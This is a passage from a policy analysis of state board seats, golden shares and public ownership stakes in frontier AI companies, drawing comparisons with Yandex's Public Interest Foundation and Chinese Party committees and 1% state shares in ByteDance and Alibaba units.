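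The hardest problem for safeguards is deniability. A formal refusal by a regulator usually leaves a document that the firm can show to a judge. But a government-appointed director can ask whether a troublesome newspaper is worth keeping as a customer and, if anyone complains, say she was asking about business risk. Huddleston and DeHaven warn that a president could likewise present political pressure as "stewardship of the public's investment".

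If the firm thinks someone in government will act on its answer to the director, the official may get his favor without using the veto or losing the 4 needed to defend it.

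## Two middle positions: officials already have the power, or the public should own without voting

A board seat may matter less than either side thinks if officials can get favors from AI firms through contracts or export rules. Some AI policy researchers expect the U.S. government to gain control over frontier AI firms gradually, through many separate measures, and call this soft nationalization. Others want the public to own part of these firms without giving the government votes.

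### Control without a seat

Under soft nationalization, a company's owners keep it, but the government adds one measure after another as its worries about national security grow. People who expect this think a full state takeover is unlikely because it would meet huge legal and political resistance and remove the competition that helped put American firms ahead. At a company like Google, the AI laboratory is also hard to separate from the rest of the business.

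The government has many lesser measures available. It could station permanent liaisons inside a laboratory, much as the nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants. It could require security clearances for leading researchers, classify their results, forbid certain customers or demand approval for very large training runs (the computing work that produces a new model). It could also seek gentler influence through contracts and joint research, or take board seats and golden shares. In one imagined arms race with China, the government puts representatives on company boards to make sure AI work speeds up defense projects. A state-appointed director could as easily push a cautious chief executive to go faster as restrain a reckless one, the role that supporters of state seats usually picture.

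Some people conclude from the government's existing powers that government board seats are harmless. If Washington can already cut a firm off from its foreign customers, as it did to Anthropic in June, a director with one vote gives it little more power to abuse. Others conclude that the seats are pointless, because an honest government could use the same powers to stop a dangerous chief executive. On this view, reformers would do better to put rules around those powers than to fight over boards.

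Both lessons assume that one power can substitute for another. The invented official from earlier wants a favor worth 3 to him. If he can block the firm's release only with an export order, and signing it and defending it in court would be a burden of 4, the firm doesn't believe his threat and refuses. If he also has a golden share that he can use in private with a burden of 1, his threat becomes believable and the firm gives in, even though he could already block the release without the share. A new veto is therefore harmless only if it is no easier to use than the powers officials already have.

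Government board seats are not pointless, because an export ban or a canceled contract punishes a firm for something the government already knows about. Neither would reveal an unlogged model that five people were using inside the company. A resident inspector might find it without a board vote. She may be the best alternative to a state-nominated director, since she would see a good deal without helping to choose the chief executive. But she could still tell an official when the firm was most vulnerable to a delay.

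The argument also mixes existing powers with ones Congress might have to create. Officials already have some leverage over firms through contracts, security clearances and emergency laws, but they would probably need a new law to require their approval for training runs.

### OpenAI's offer and what followed

A share normally combines a claim on profits with a vote. Discussions in Washington in 2026 about stakes in AI firms were mostly about the profits.

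*US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year before it became public. OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund, perhaps one like the "Public Wealth Fund" it had proposed in a policy paper. That fund would invest in frontier developers and in companies that use AI, and it could pay its returns to households. On June 5 Trump confirmed the talks, telling reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public". He added that he and Senator Sanders, who wanted a 50% stake, were not so far apart on economics.

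Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put OpenAI's proposed donation at 1% to 5%. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) cited a July Financial Times report that put it at 5%. Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give the same share, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). But Microsoft and Meta had reportedly shown little interest, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*.

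In July a source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). We don't know from this what Anthropic thought of the idea. Even without such talks, the government had just imposed and lifted export controls on two Anthropic models. As far as outsiders could see, it had used more power over Anthropic, which had offered it no shares, than over the firm that had. This fits the soft nationalization view well.

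Altman said the donation was meant to give Americans more of the gains from AI. The Council on Foreign Relations discussion *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raised other possible motives, such as making friends with Trump or winning government contracts. If those were the motives, the offer would resemble the bargains in Shleifer and Vishny's model, except that the payment would go to a public fund instead of a politician.

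No AI developer had publicly agreed to hand over a stake by early December. In November Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, still treated the idea as under consideration and objected that it would concentrate even more power in Washington. On December 1, AIAIAI.FYI's *Trump raised idea of US government taking equity stake in Nvidia* (2026) relayed a Semafor report that Trump had talked about the government buying part of the chipmaker. A purchase would cost public money, unlike OpenAI's donation. The government has also obtained shares in return for grants, and in May the Commerce Department agreed to give nine quantum computing companies $2.013 billion on those terms. But the American Action Forum points out that stakes in the big AI firms would be Washington's first in an industry's most dominant companies.

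### What each kind of stake would do

In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which forms of public ownership redistribute the gains from AI and which strengthen public oversight. The distinction is useful because a plan can redistribute a lot while adding almost no oversight, or the reverse.

| Plan | Who gets the gains | What control comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill: 50% of the shares | Americans, through annual payments | Full votes, and as many directors as the shares allow |
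| OpenAI's offer: up to 5% | Possibly households, through a fund | Deutscher's account mentions no votes or seats |
| A passive public fund | The public, in proportion to the stake | Capped or suspended votes |
| A tax on AI firms, as Sanders and Schneier prefer | The treasury | None through ownership |

Even if OpenAI's donated shares carried ordinary votes, they would bring little formal control, because the OpenAI Foundation would still choose the directors. At Anthropic, the founders hold just over half of the general vote. If all ordinary shares counted equally, 5% of them would carry about 2.5% of the general vote and no say over the directors whom the trust elects. The terms of a stake can reduce its influence further, as they did at Intel.

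Some supporters of public ownership want it to be passive. To limit political interference, Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* recommends a fund separate from any ministry that regulates, buys or deploys AI, with its voting rights capped or suspended. Omarova (2026) compares three institutions that could hold public investments: a sovereign wealth fund like Norway's, a development bank like Germany's and a state holding company like Singapore's. She argues that the success of such a policy depends largely on the institution's design.

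How the government acquires the shares may matter too. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for a tax that companies would pay in stock, with conflict-of-interest rules. They expect the tax to be more transparent and accountable than deals the administration makes on its own, because Congress would have to pass it. They cite public funds in Alaska, Norway and Abu Dhabi, and California's public pension fund, to show that governments can own shares in private companies within a market economy. These precedents are weaker for AI, because most companies the funds invest in are not about to build something their government may urgently need to stop.

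Some who favor public ownership think the public should keep its voting rights. Todd Tucker, quoted in *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), thinks the money matters less than "greater democratic control over our era's most disruptive technology". A fund that never votes would leave founders and executives with as much power as before, so anyone worried mainly about insider capture would need another check as well.

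A passive stake still leaves a danger from officials, because rules that lower a firm's value would cost the public fund money. Suppose a fund owns 5% of a firm worth $1 trillion, and a new safety rule would cut the firm's value by a tenth. The fund would lose $5 billion, or $50 billion if it owned half. According to ChinaTechNews' *Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan would make ‘George Orwell blush’* (2026), Michael Bloomberg made a similar objection in a July column, warning that Washington would turn from a regulator into an investor with an interest in profit, and that this would lead to cronyism. He thought Americans could buy shares once the companies went public, though people without savings would gain little.

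Defenders can reply that the government already has an interest in profits because it taxes them, but a corporate tax applies to all competitors. If a customer leaves Anthropic for OpenAI, tax revenue may hardly change, while a fund that owns only OpenAI gains. Altman's plan for every leading firm to contribute to the fund would reduce the incentive to favor one of them over another, although the government would still have a reason to protect them all from a newcomer.

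Keeping public stakes passive has some precedent. *The Shareholder's Brake*, a newsletter essay, notes that after the 2008 financial crisis the U.S. government owned most of General Motors and parts of many banks while writing the rules they followed. It says the bank stakes were deliberately temporary and largely non-voting, because a permanent government owner is compromised as a regulator. But it argues that governments in this position have tended to let their interests as owners outweigh their duties as regulators. A permanent fund that sent every household a yearly check could make this worse, since few politicians would want to shrink the check before an election.

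The case for passive ownership is also hard to combine with the soft nationalization argument. If officials can already steer AI firms through contracts and export rules, making the government's shares non-voting would remove little of their power, and owning the shares would still give them a new reason to use that power.

### Checks outside the firm

Other proposals place the check outside the firm and try to prevent any one executive from controlling it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy scholar Dean Ball (2025), proposes that private organizations certify AI firms. Ball distrusts a single government regulator, partly because lawyers, doctors, media companies and others whose work AI threatens could lobby it to hold the technology back.

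Under his plan, a government commission would license several competing certifiers. Each would publish safety and security standards and audit its clients once a year. Joining would be voluntary, but a certified firm could not be sued for harm that customers caused by misusing its models. A firm would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and its certifier could withdraw the protection if the firm broke the standards.

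Ball relies on a penalty to stop firms from all choosing the most lenient certifier. If a certifier ignored one client's failures and a major harm followed, the commission could revoke its license, and all its other clients would lose their protection too. A careful firm would therefore have a reason to avoid a careless certifier.

This gives officials less leverage over a firm than a golden share does. A firm that lost its certificate could still release its model, though it would face more lawsuits. An official who revoked a certifier's license to hurt one firm would also hurt the certifier's other clients, who would probably protest. Ball would bar the commission from making broad rules and let it judge applicants only on their technical ability.

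The weak point is license renewal. A certifier that expects trouble from the commission may treat a disfavored firm harshly without being asked to. The firm can switch to a competitor, but every competitor needs a license from the same commission. Ball suggests that the commission include the heads of the federal standards agency and the White House science office, along with appointees of Congress and the president, so a president could choose several members. Ball admits that the system, like any other, could be corrupted.

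Ball's plan would also do little to stop a chief executive who wanted a secret copy of a model, because he could refuse to join or hide the copy from a yearly audit. Ball wants oversight to cover whole firms, including their internal models, but he designed the plan mainly to prevent physical harm and loss of property.

A plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would eventually have more force. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe it in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Firms would submit models to a standards body up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. The body would be patterned on FINRA, which the U.S. brokerage industry funds to regulate itself under government supervision. Firms would take part voluntarily at first, but later no model could be deployed in the United States without going through the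 process. The body would then have something close to an approval power, and anyone who controlled the body could delay a release.

In July the administration was considering a similar body, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* later reported that a draft order had circulated inside the government and then stalled. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) also called for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control.

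Nguyen and his co-authors, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think the body's independence depends largely on who pays for what. They compare evaluators funded by AI firms to the credit-rating agencies that lost public trust in 2008, after issuers of securities had paid for their own ratings. They would therefore fund the writing of standards only with money from outside the industry. AI firms could pay for shared testing tools, while public-interest institutions carried out the evaluations. They suggest, for example, pairing RAND, for its experience with classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, for its knowledge of civil rights.

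They would also put funding and access into the same multiyear agreements, so that a firm could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include the firm's undeployed internal models. This would do more than Ball's yearly audit to help find a chief executive's second copy, but evaluators would still need logs or a whistleblower to learn of an undeclared copy.

Officials could still pressure the evaluators. RAND does much of its work under federal contracts, so an administration could threaten its income without touching the AI program. Officials could also exploit secrecy. Nguyen and his co-authors would let a small group of intelligence officials help improve the tests but not write them. They also want rules from the start on which findings are public, which go only to the firm and which are classified, because they expect secrecy to expand if nobody defines its limits. If officials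 then blocked a model that had earned a good public rating, they would at least have to explain why.

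## Does a formal veto get used? Yandex and its public interest foundation

Yandex runs Russia's leading search engine and ride-hailing service, and it has had a golden share since 2009. That makes it one of the few technology companies where a veto like those proposed for AI firms has existed long enough to study its effects.

### From a state bank to a foundation

By 2008 Yandex was planning to sell shares in the United States, and its growing influence worried the Kremlin. The first golden share went to Sberbank, a state-owned bank, which could use it to stop any single investor from building up a 25% stake. The Bell's *Yandex* describes the bank as the state's "eyes and ears" inside the company.

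Ten years later the government wanted more control, and a bill in parliament would have barred foreigners from owning more than 20% of a Russian internet company. Yandex's parent was a Dutch company listed on Nasdaq in New York, so it could not have kept its ownership structure under the bill. The proposed limit later rose to 49%, according to bne IntelliNews' *Yandex sets up NGO to hold its golden share*, but investors still feared that the state would take control.

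On November 18, 2019, Yandex announced a compromise. A new Public Interest Foundation would take over Sberbank's golden share, and the threshold for blocking a stake would fall from 25% to 10%. The foundation would also gain powers over data, intellectual property and, in some circumstances, management. Lawmakers dropped the bill, according to InvestFuture's *Yandex. The worst is over*. Shareholders approved the plan a month later.

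Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, denied that the government had been involved in Yandex's restructuring plan. A source close to the Kremlin suggested otherwise in *Russia's Yandex Proposes New Governance Structure Amid Kremlin Pressure*, a report by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Proposes Sweeping Restructure to Allay Government Concerns* (2019) cited a Russian newspaper's report that officials had helped draw up the plan. Yandex's managers said state agencies had negotiated and approved it, which makes the denial hard to believe.

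### Who could block what

The Public Interest Foundation's *Charter*, as Yandex filed it before the shareholders' vote, gave the foundation a board of eleven. Three members were Yandex's chief executive and two managers he chose. Five universities named one member each. The last three came from a business lobby, a business school and a fund that supports a Moscow school.

Most of the foundation's important decisions needed the votes of all five university members and at least one other, so one independent university could stop the other ten members from acting. Such a refusal protects the company when the foundation wants to dismiss a manager, but blocks the company when it needs the foundation's consent.

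| Decision | Votes needed | If one university member refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Let a buyer acquire 10% or more of Yandex | Five university members plus one other | The purchase cannot go ahead |
| Let Yandex make a sensitive deal that its own committee has not backed | Five university members plus one other | The deal cannot go ahead |
| Dismiss the head of the Russian business for breaking the governance rules | Five university members plus one other | The head stays |
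| Dismiss the head of the Russian business over national security | Five university members plus two others | The head stays |

Yandex kept some control over the foundation. Only companies in its group could fund it, and the three Yandex members controlled the budget because each had five votes on it. The foundation's executive director had to be one of these three members. But each university could replace its member at any time by sending a letter. If Russian citizens and the Russian state lost their combined majority of Yandex's votes, the company would lose one of its three seats and a university would gain one.

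The foundation named two of the twelve directors on Yandex's own board, as Meduza's *So we aren't shaken* (2019) reported. Two directors could not win a vote there, but they had other ways to influence the company. One of them sat on the committee that nominates directors, where, according to Yandex, he would have a say over four seats. Both also joined the chief executive on a new Public Interest Committee, which dealt with four subjects:

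- transfers of important intellectual property
- transfers of Russian users' personal data to foreigners
- changes to the company's policies on protecting that data
- agreements with foreign states or intergovernmental organizations

Yandex's *Public Interest Committee Charter* (2019) required the committee's three members to agree unanimously. Suppose Yandex wanted to give a German mapping company direct access to data on Russian users. If the chief executive was in favor and one of the foundation's directors was against, the committee would be deadlocked. After ten business days the company's board could go ahead, but only with the foundation's consent, which required all five university members to agree. Two people, one on the committee and one at the foundation, could therefore stop the deal. The foundation's charter did not require it to give reasons.

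The foundation could also temporarily replace the general director of Yandex LLC, the Russian operating company, in two situations. One was if Yandex broke the new governance rules, for example by removing the foundation's directors or giving foreigners data without permission. The foundation had to warn the company first. In the data example, Yandex would then have 60 days to cancel the deal, challenge it in court or obtain the missing consent. If it did none of these, the foundation could call a meeting of Yandex LLC to dismiss the general director and appoint an interim one. If the interim director did not fix the problem within another 60 days, the foundation's grounds for stepping in would lapse.

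The other situation concerned Russia's national security, where the foundation could give the company as little as seven days. A dismissal needed two votes besides those of the universities, and the business lobby and the business school could supply both, so the three Yandex members could not block it by themselves. They would at least have known about it, because the foundation had to decide at an in-person meeting and have a notary certify the decision.

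None of the committee's four subjects covered what Yandex showed people in its news service or search results. An official who wanted a headline removed would have had to make an informal request, use some other power or persuade the foundation that the headline threatened national security. The list also did little to restrain the company's own executives. A chief executive could have misused Russian users' data without the committee's consent, as long as he kept the data inside the company and did not change the written policies.

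### The eligibility rules and the people chosen

The rules on who could join the foundation seemed to keep the state at a distance. Members from outside Yandex could not work for state corporations or state-controlled companies. They also could not hold public office or help run a political party, or have done either in the previous two full calendar years. They had to confirm all this in a questionnaire every year, and Yandex could ask a large accounting firm to examine a disputed case.

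But all five universities were federal state institutions, as their full legal names in the charter show. The rules excluded people who worked for state companies and government bodies but did not mention state universities, so a rector could apparently draw a state salary and still qualify.

The people who took the seats give more reason for doubt. In 2020 The Bell's *Putin election campaign chief given role in Yandex management* reported that Yelena Shmeleva, a co-head of Putin's 2018 election campaign, would lead the foundation. She also ran a fund for gifted students, and Putin chaired its board. Her campaign work fell within the two-year limit, but it did not necessarily count as a public office or a party post, so the rules did not clearly exclude her.

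Another member was Alexander Dyukov, whom The Bell described as chairman of the board of the state-owned oil company Gazprom Neft. It is harder to see how he qualified, though a chairman might not count as an employee. The foundation could also waive the rules for a member from one of the three non-university bodies if two Yandex members and two university members agreed, but we don't know whether it did so for Dyukov.

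The two directors on Yandex's own board did not have to meet these rules. The foundation's charter referred instead to separate requirements in the parent company's articles. Those requirements did not exclude Alexei Yakovitsky, whom Yandex proposed in 2019 together with Alexei Komissarov, a vice-rector of the presidential academy of public administration. Yakovitsky was then chief executive of VTB Capital, the investment arm of a state-controlled bank. As an employee of a state-controlled company, he could not have represented a university at the foundation. On this point at least, the rules were looser for the directors, who would see more of the company's secrets.

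### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 severely strained the compromise. Nasdaq halted trading in Yandex's shares within days. Arkady Volozh, the founder and chief executive, gave up all his positions that year. In June, his family trust, which had 45.1% of the votes, began voting as the board recommended, according to Interfax's *Yandex N.V. shareholders approve sale of Russian business to group of investors*.

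In April 2022 Yandex announced that it would sell its news service and its blogging platform, Zen, to VK, another large Russian internet company. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Yandex Sells News and Blogging Products to VK* (2022) said the deal still needed approval from corporate and regulatory authorities. Under the final agreement in August, Yandex also gave up its main page and received a food delivery business in return. Yandex (2022) said its board and management made the decision because they had concluded that leaving the media business was best for shareholders and other stakeholders.

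This may be the most relevant episode in the case for AI firms, because it concerned influence over public opinion. The foundation's role is unclear. The Public Interest Committee may have reviewed the sale, because its remit included some transfers of intellectual property from the Russian operating company to other Russian firms. If it did, the foundation's two directors either agreed to the sale or failed to stop it.

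Politicians also dealt with the company's future directly. In November 2022 Alexei Kudrin, then the head of Russia's state audit office, met Putin to settle how to divide Yandex's assets. *Кудрин утвердил с Путиным схему раздела активов «Яндекса»* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2022) relayed a report by The Bell, which cited two people who knew the outcome. Under the plan, Kudrin would leave his government post, receive about 5% of the parent company's shares and lead a new body that controlled Yandex's main decisions. Volozh would receive licenses to develop some of the businesses abroad. If the account is right, a serving official negotiated his own future role at a private company with the president, without needing a seat on the foundation.

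A month later, Volozh told employees that a restructuring was "very wise and necessary" in the circumstances, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Arkady Volozh, founder of Russia's tech giant Yandex, to leave company* (2022).

In the restructuring that followed, Yandex agreed in February 2024 to sell all its Russian businesses for 475 billion rubles, or about $5.2 billion. Those businesses brought in more than 95% of its revenue. Russia required sellers from "unfriendly" countries, including the Netherlands, to accept no more than half the appraised value. The buyer was an investment fund owned by Yandex's Russian managers (35%), a fund belonging to the oil company Lukoil (15%) and three businessmen (the rest).

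In Yandex's *Shareholder Circular* (2024), the board said that the sale needed the foundation's prior approval and that the foundation intended to give it. This approval is the clearest recorded use of the foundation's powers. The main accounts of the case do not mention a veto, although an objection inside the committee might never have become public.

Yakovitsky, one of the foundation's nominees, also helped plan the sale. He sat on a four-member special committee that considered alternatives, such as moving the parent company to Russia or selling only a controlling stake. After the sale he joined the board of the new Russian parent as a representative of the buyers' fund, according to Russian Search News. The sellers would have had good reason to ask whether he favored the buyers during the negotiations, though the appointment does not prove that he did.

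The foundation survived the sale. The Dutch company took back the old golden share without payment and planned to cancel it, while the foundation was to receive a new one in the Russian parent. Interfax's *Public Interest Foundation to remain owner of 'golden share' in Russian Yandex* also reported that a managers' fund would hold a second special share that would let management veto certain decisions. One of the foundation's representatives on the new board was Andrey Betin, who ran "Russia – Country of Opportunities", a state-backed talent program. Yandex's *Board of Directors* lists him as an independent director.

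### Did the veto change anything?

The foundation was one of several bodies that could have stopped the 2024 sale. A government commission, whose members came from the presidential administration, the central bank and the economy and finance ministries, had to approve the sale unanimously. Putin had to consent personally because the sale included a bank. The central bank and the competition authority also had to agree. Without the foundation, the state could still have blocked the sale in any of these ways. The discount came from the government's exit rules, not the golden share.

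Yandex also had reason to fear a state takeover if it did not sell. In 2023 the Russian state took control of the local businesses of Danone, the French dairy company, and Carlsberg, the Danish brewer. Carlsberg had already signed an agreement with a buyer, but a presidential decree overrode it. Yandex warned its shareholders that the same could happen to it if its own sale fell through. The foundation's approval is therefore weak evidence that its members were serving the Kremlin, since honest members might have approved the sale to avoid a takeover.

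Wartime law and direct pressure therefore explain the 2024 outcome much better than the foundation does. But by then the president could take over a foreign-owned company by decree. The foundation may have mattered more in 2019, when the government was still trying to achieve its aims through a bill in parliament.

Volozh called the foundation a "golden share 2.0". He said it would guarantee that neither a foreign investor nor a domestic business group could buy the company. ITMO News, published by one of the nominating universities, reported that managers thought the foundation would protect national interests while keeping international investors confident. On this view, Yandex accepted a limited veto to avoid a law that would have forced out many of its owners, and so remained a private company.

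Some evidence supports him. Lawmakers dropped the bill, Yandex kept its foreign shareholders, and its shares continued to trade in New York until the war. A limited veto may have been the least harmful concession Yandex could offer a government determined to get something. The foundation could have had this effect without ever using the veto.

However, the state had held one veto through Sberbank, and after ten years it sought a stronger one. The second compromise lasted little more than two years before the war undermined it. The foundation then approved the company's sale to a domestic group, one of the outcomes Volozh had said it would prevent. According to The Bell, the Kremlin official who oversaw the search for buyers was Sergey Kiriyenko, and the buyers' fund did not have to disclose its ultimate owners. Yandex remained formally private, but outsiders could no longer be sure who owned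 it.

It is difficult to learn much from the lack of a known veto. Managers may have avoided proposing deals that the foundation would reject, such as a large sale of shares to a foreign investor. The foundation's directors may have settled their objections privately with the chief executive. Or the Kremlin may have got what it wanted in other ways, without needing a veto. The committee's minutes would help distinguish these explanations. So would evidence on whether Yandex made fewer foreign licensing and data deals after 2019 than it otherwise would have, though the war limits the period that can be studied to about two years.

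In Russia after 2022, officials could threaten to seize a company at little risk to themselves, so a veto did not add much to their power. The same charter could have a much larger effect in a country where courts and newspapers make open threats risky for officials.

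## Party committees and one-percent state shares in Chinese technology firms

China has brought politics into private companies on a much larger scale than Russia has. Most private firms in China have a Chinese Communist Party organization, and state bodies have bought 1% stakes, with board seats, in units of ByteDance and Alibaba. Researchers can compare large numbers of Chinese firms, so they can test some claims about political control that they could not settle from Yandex alone.

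### What a Party committee does

Article 18 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2023) calls for a Party organization in every company, set up under the Party's constitution, and requires the company to provide the "necessary conditions" for its activities. According to CSIS's *The New Challenge of Communist Corporate Governance*, the duty applies to firms with three or more Party members. The duty dates from 1993, but officials enforced it only lightly for almost twenty years. In 2012 the Party called these organizations its "fighting bastion" inside enterprises and began a drive to set up more. By 2018 it reported that 73.1% of private companies had one, up from 58.4% in 2013.

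*Corporate Governance with Chinese Characteristics* (Beck and Brødsgaard, 2022), which draws on official documents and interviews, found that the Party dominates both decision-making and appointments in state-owned firms. The board must refer major questions to the Party committee before deciding them. In private firms the committee has a narrower role, which Mainstream Weekly describes as making sure that the company obeys the law and promoting its "healthy development". Most Party branches in private firms do little more than organize study sessions and social gatherings.

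Some Party committees do more than others. CVTE, an electronics maker in Guangzhou, has about 1,700 Party members among its 6,000 employees. These members elect the Party secretary, who is also the company's chief strategic resources officer. The committee member responsible for discipline also heads risk control. The chief executive and the directors do not sit on the committee. At the internet company NetEase, the Party secretary is one of twelve vice presidents. A NetEase manager said in 2023 that the committee had no influence on commercial decisions. But around two national Party congresses, a team guided by the committee checked the company's news and advertising and made more than 200 suggestions. At Lion TCR, a small biotechnology firm, the chief executive called the committee's function symbolic.

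These double jobs make the committee a doubtful check on a chief executive. A risk control director may see things an outside director never would, but he works for the person he would have to report. Some owners have also used Party organizations for their own benefit. The arrangement is more useful to the Party for passing requests to management, as it could do with NetEase's news pages.

Even so, some owners fear losing control. According to a commentary in Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, founding families strongly prefer to keep absolute control of their firms, which makes Party building there harder. CNAS's *Against Atrophy* (2019) recounts that foreign companies became alarmed from 2015 onward, when Party representatives in some of them demanded a say in layoffs and promotions. The Party could use control over promotions to reward loyal managers as well as to restrain bad ones.

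### Which firms wrote the Party into their charters

In 2015 China's leaders told state-owned firms to write the Party's role into their articles of association, and two years later the agency that oversees state firms published model wording. *Party Building or Noisy Signaling* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) divides this wording into ten provisions. Some were symbolic, such as a promise to follow the Party's constitution, while others gave the Party a part in decisions or appointments. The policy did not apply to private firms, so any that followed it had no legal duty to do so.

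Lin and Milhaupt searched the disclosures of all 3,446 nonfinancial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen for amendments between 2015 and 2018. About 90% of the state-owned firms had adopted at least some of the wording, which left roughly one in ten that had ignored a mandatory policy. Among private firms, 143 of 2,438 had adopted some of it, or just under 6%. The two groups chose different provisions:

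| Provision | Share of adopting state-owned firms | Share of adopting private firms |
|---|---|---|
| The firm sets up a Party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| The board consults the committee before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Management consults the committee before major decisions | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| The Party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| The chairman is also the Party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

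Only about 2% of all the private firms had promised that their boards would consult the Party. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that most private adopters wanted to signal loyalty without giving up control.

The results also suggest that private firms with political connections felt more need to signal. Firms were 2.6 to 2.9 percentage points more likely to adopt if a director or the chief executive had held a government or Party post of at least middle rank, a large difference when the average adoption rate is below 6%. Private firms in heavily regulated industries, such as mining and transportation, were not detectably more likely to adopt. This counts somewhat against the idea that firms give way to politicians mainly because they need permits. But the measure did not treat internet platforms, which depend heavily on licenses, as a regulated industry.

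Private firms soon came under pressure to give the Party a formal role. In December 2019 the Party and the cabinet called on them for the first time to set up Party committees and take up Party building. By 2022 nearly half of listed private firms had put the Party in their charters, although about 82% of those used only the standard wording from the Company Law. A firm may worry about refusing even a harmless gesture once its competitors have made it.

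Ordinary company law slowed the campaign a little. A charter amendment needs two-thirds of the shareholders' votes, and in January 2017 the shareholders of Tianjin Real Estate Development, a state-owned firm, voted one down. Officials then suspended such votes wherever the state held less than two-thirds of the shares. The company held a second vote in May, and the amendment passed almost unanimously. Outside investors had some influence even against the Party. State-owned firms with large outside shareholders were less likely to adopt any provisions, and those also listed in Hong Kong or abroad adopted about one fewer of the ten provisions.

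### One percent of the right subsidiary

A special management share is China's version of a golden share. A state-backed fund or company buys about 1% of a firm and receives a board seat, a veto over key business decisions or both, according to a news report carried by Sawt Beirut. Sayari (2026), which sells data on corporate ownership, traces the idea to guidance from President Xi Jinping in 2013. The aim was to let media companies raise private and foreign money and compete abroad while the government kept some influence over them.

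ByteDance is the best-known case. In April 2021 a company called WangTouZhongWen bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology. As Yang and Goh (2021) reported from corporate records, this subsidiary held some of the licenses for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao. The buyer had three state owners, which BNN Bloomberg (2021) identified as:

- the China Internet Investment Fund, which the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, controls
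- China Media Group, the national broadcaster
- the investment arm of Beijing's city government

The buyer paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. At that price the whole subsidiary would have been worth only $31 million, so the deal was plainly not about money. The state's 1% stake came with one of three board seats, which went to Wu Shugang, whom the South China Morning Post described as a government official. ByteDance had negotiated to keep the state out of its parent company, which owned TikTok.

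Investors and lawyers in China told Oster and Osawa, of The Information, that Tencent, Alibaba and Kuaishou would probably be next. They were right about Alibaba. In September 2022 an arm of the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group took 1% of a Shanghai unit of Youku, Alibaba's video service, and appointed Jin Jun, the general manager of one of its own subsidiaries, to the board.

A few months later, a company under the internet regulator's fund bought 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, another Alibaba unit. Reports based on different company databases date the purchase to December 2022 or January 4, 2023. BNN Bloomberg (2023) found that a new director with the same name as an official at the regulator joined on January 4. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that officials were by then also discussing a share in a Tencent unit.

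Corporate records are good evidence of who bought the shares and joined the boards, but not of why. Inquirer's *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units* cites a Financial Times report that Beijing wanted tighter control over content on Youku and the web browser UCWeb. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment.

Companies do not always identify such stakes as the state's in their own documents. Weibo's Hong Kong listing document, published on HKEXnews, shows that WangTouTongDa (Beijing) Technology owned 1% of the unit that held Weibo's important licenses. The document describes WangTouTongDa as a "third-party minority stake holder", although its name follows the same pattern as the names of the state's companies at ByteDance and Alibaba.

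None of these records shows how the state's directors voted or what they asked for. Their influence would also be hard to detect from the platforms' content, because the internet regulator already had power over what they published. If Douyin removed a video, outsiders could not tell whether Wu or the regulator had prompted the removal.

The most worrying feature of the arrangement is that the company's regulator also chooses one of its directors. If that official asks about a news story at a board meeting, the other directors know his agency can punish the company, so they may do as he wants even though he has only one of three votes. At U.S. Steel, by contrast, the government's director comes from the Commerce Department, which does not regulate the company's products in the same way. An AI firm whose safety regulator also chose one of its directors would be closer to ByteDance's position.

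### Do Party organizations restrain managers?

Party organizations seem to change how private firms treat their staff. Private firms with a Party branch are more likely to sign labor contracts and offer stable jobs, especially where unemployment is high. This fits Shleifer and Vishny's model, because officials gain most from secure employment in those regions. In *Do private firms invest more in environmental protection under political control*, Guo, Wen and Hu (2024) used a national survey and found that private firms with Party committees also invested more in protecting the environment.

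The weakness of these comparisons is that large, well-connected firms are more likely to have an active Party organization and might have treated workers better even without one. To address this, Huang and Yang (2025) studied the securities regulator's 2018 requirement that listed companies set up a Party branch. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes at firms the rule affected with changes over the same period at firms it affected less. Employment grew faster at firms that formed a branch.

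Huang and Yang found that hiring came closer to what the firms needed, mostly because understaffed firms took on more people. If the branches had just demanded useless jobs, as in Shleifer and Vishny's model, the new hires would have made the firms less efficient. The study is therefore evidence that political influence doesn't always produce waste, at least for listed companies under this rule.

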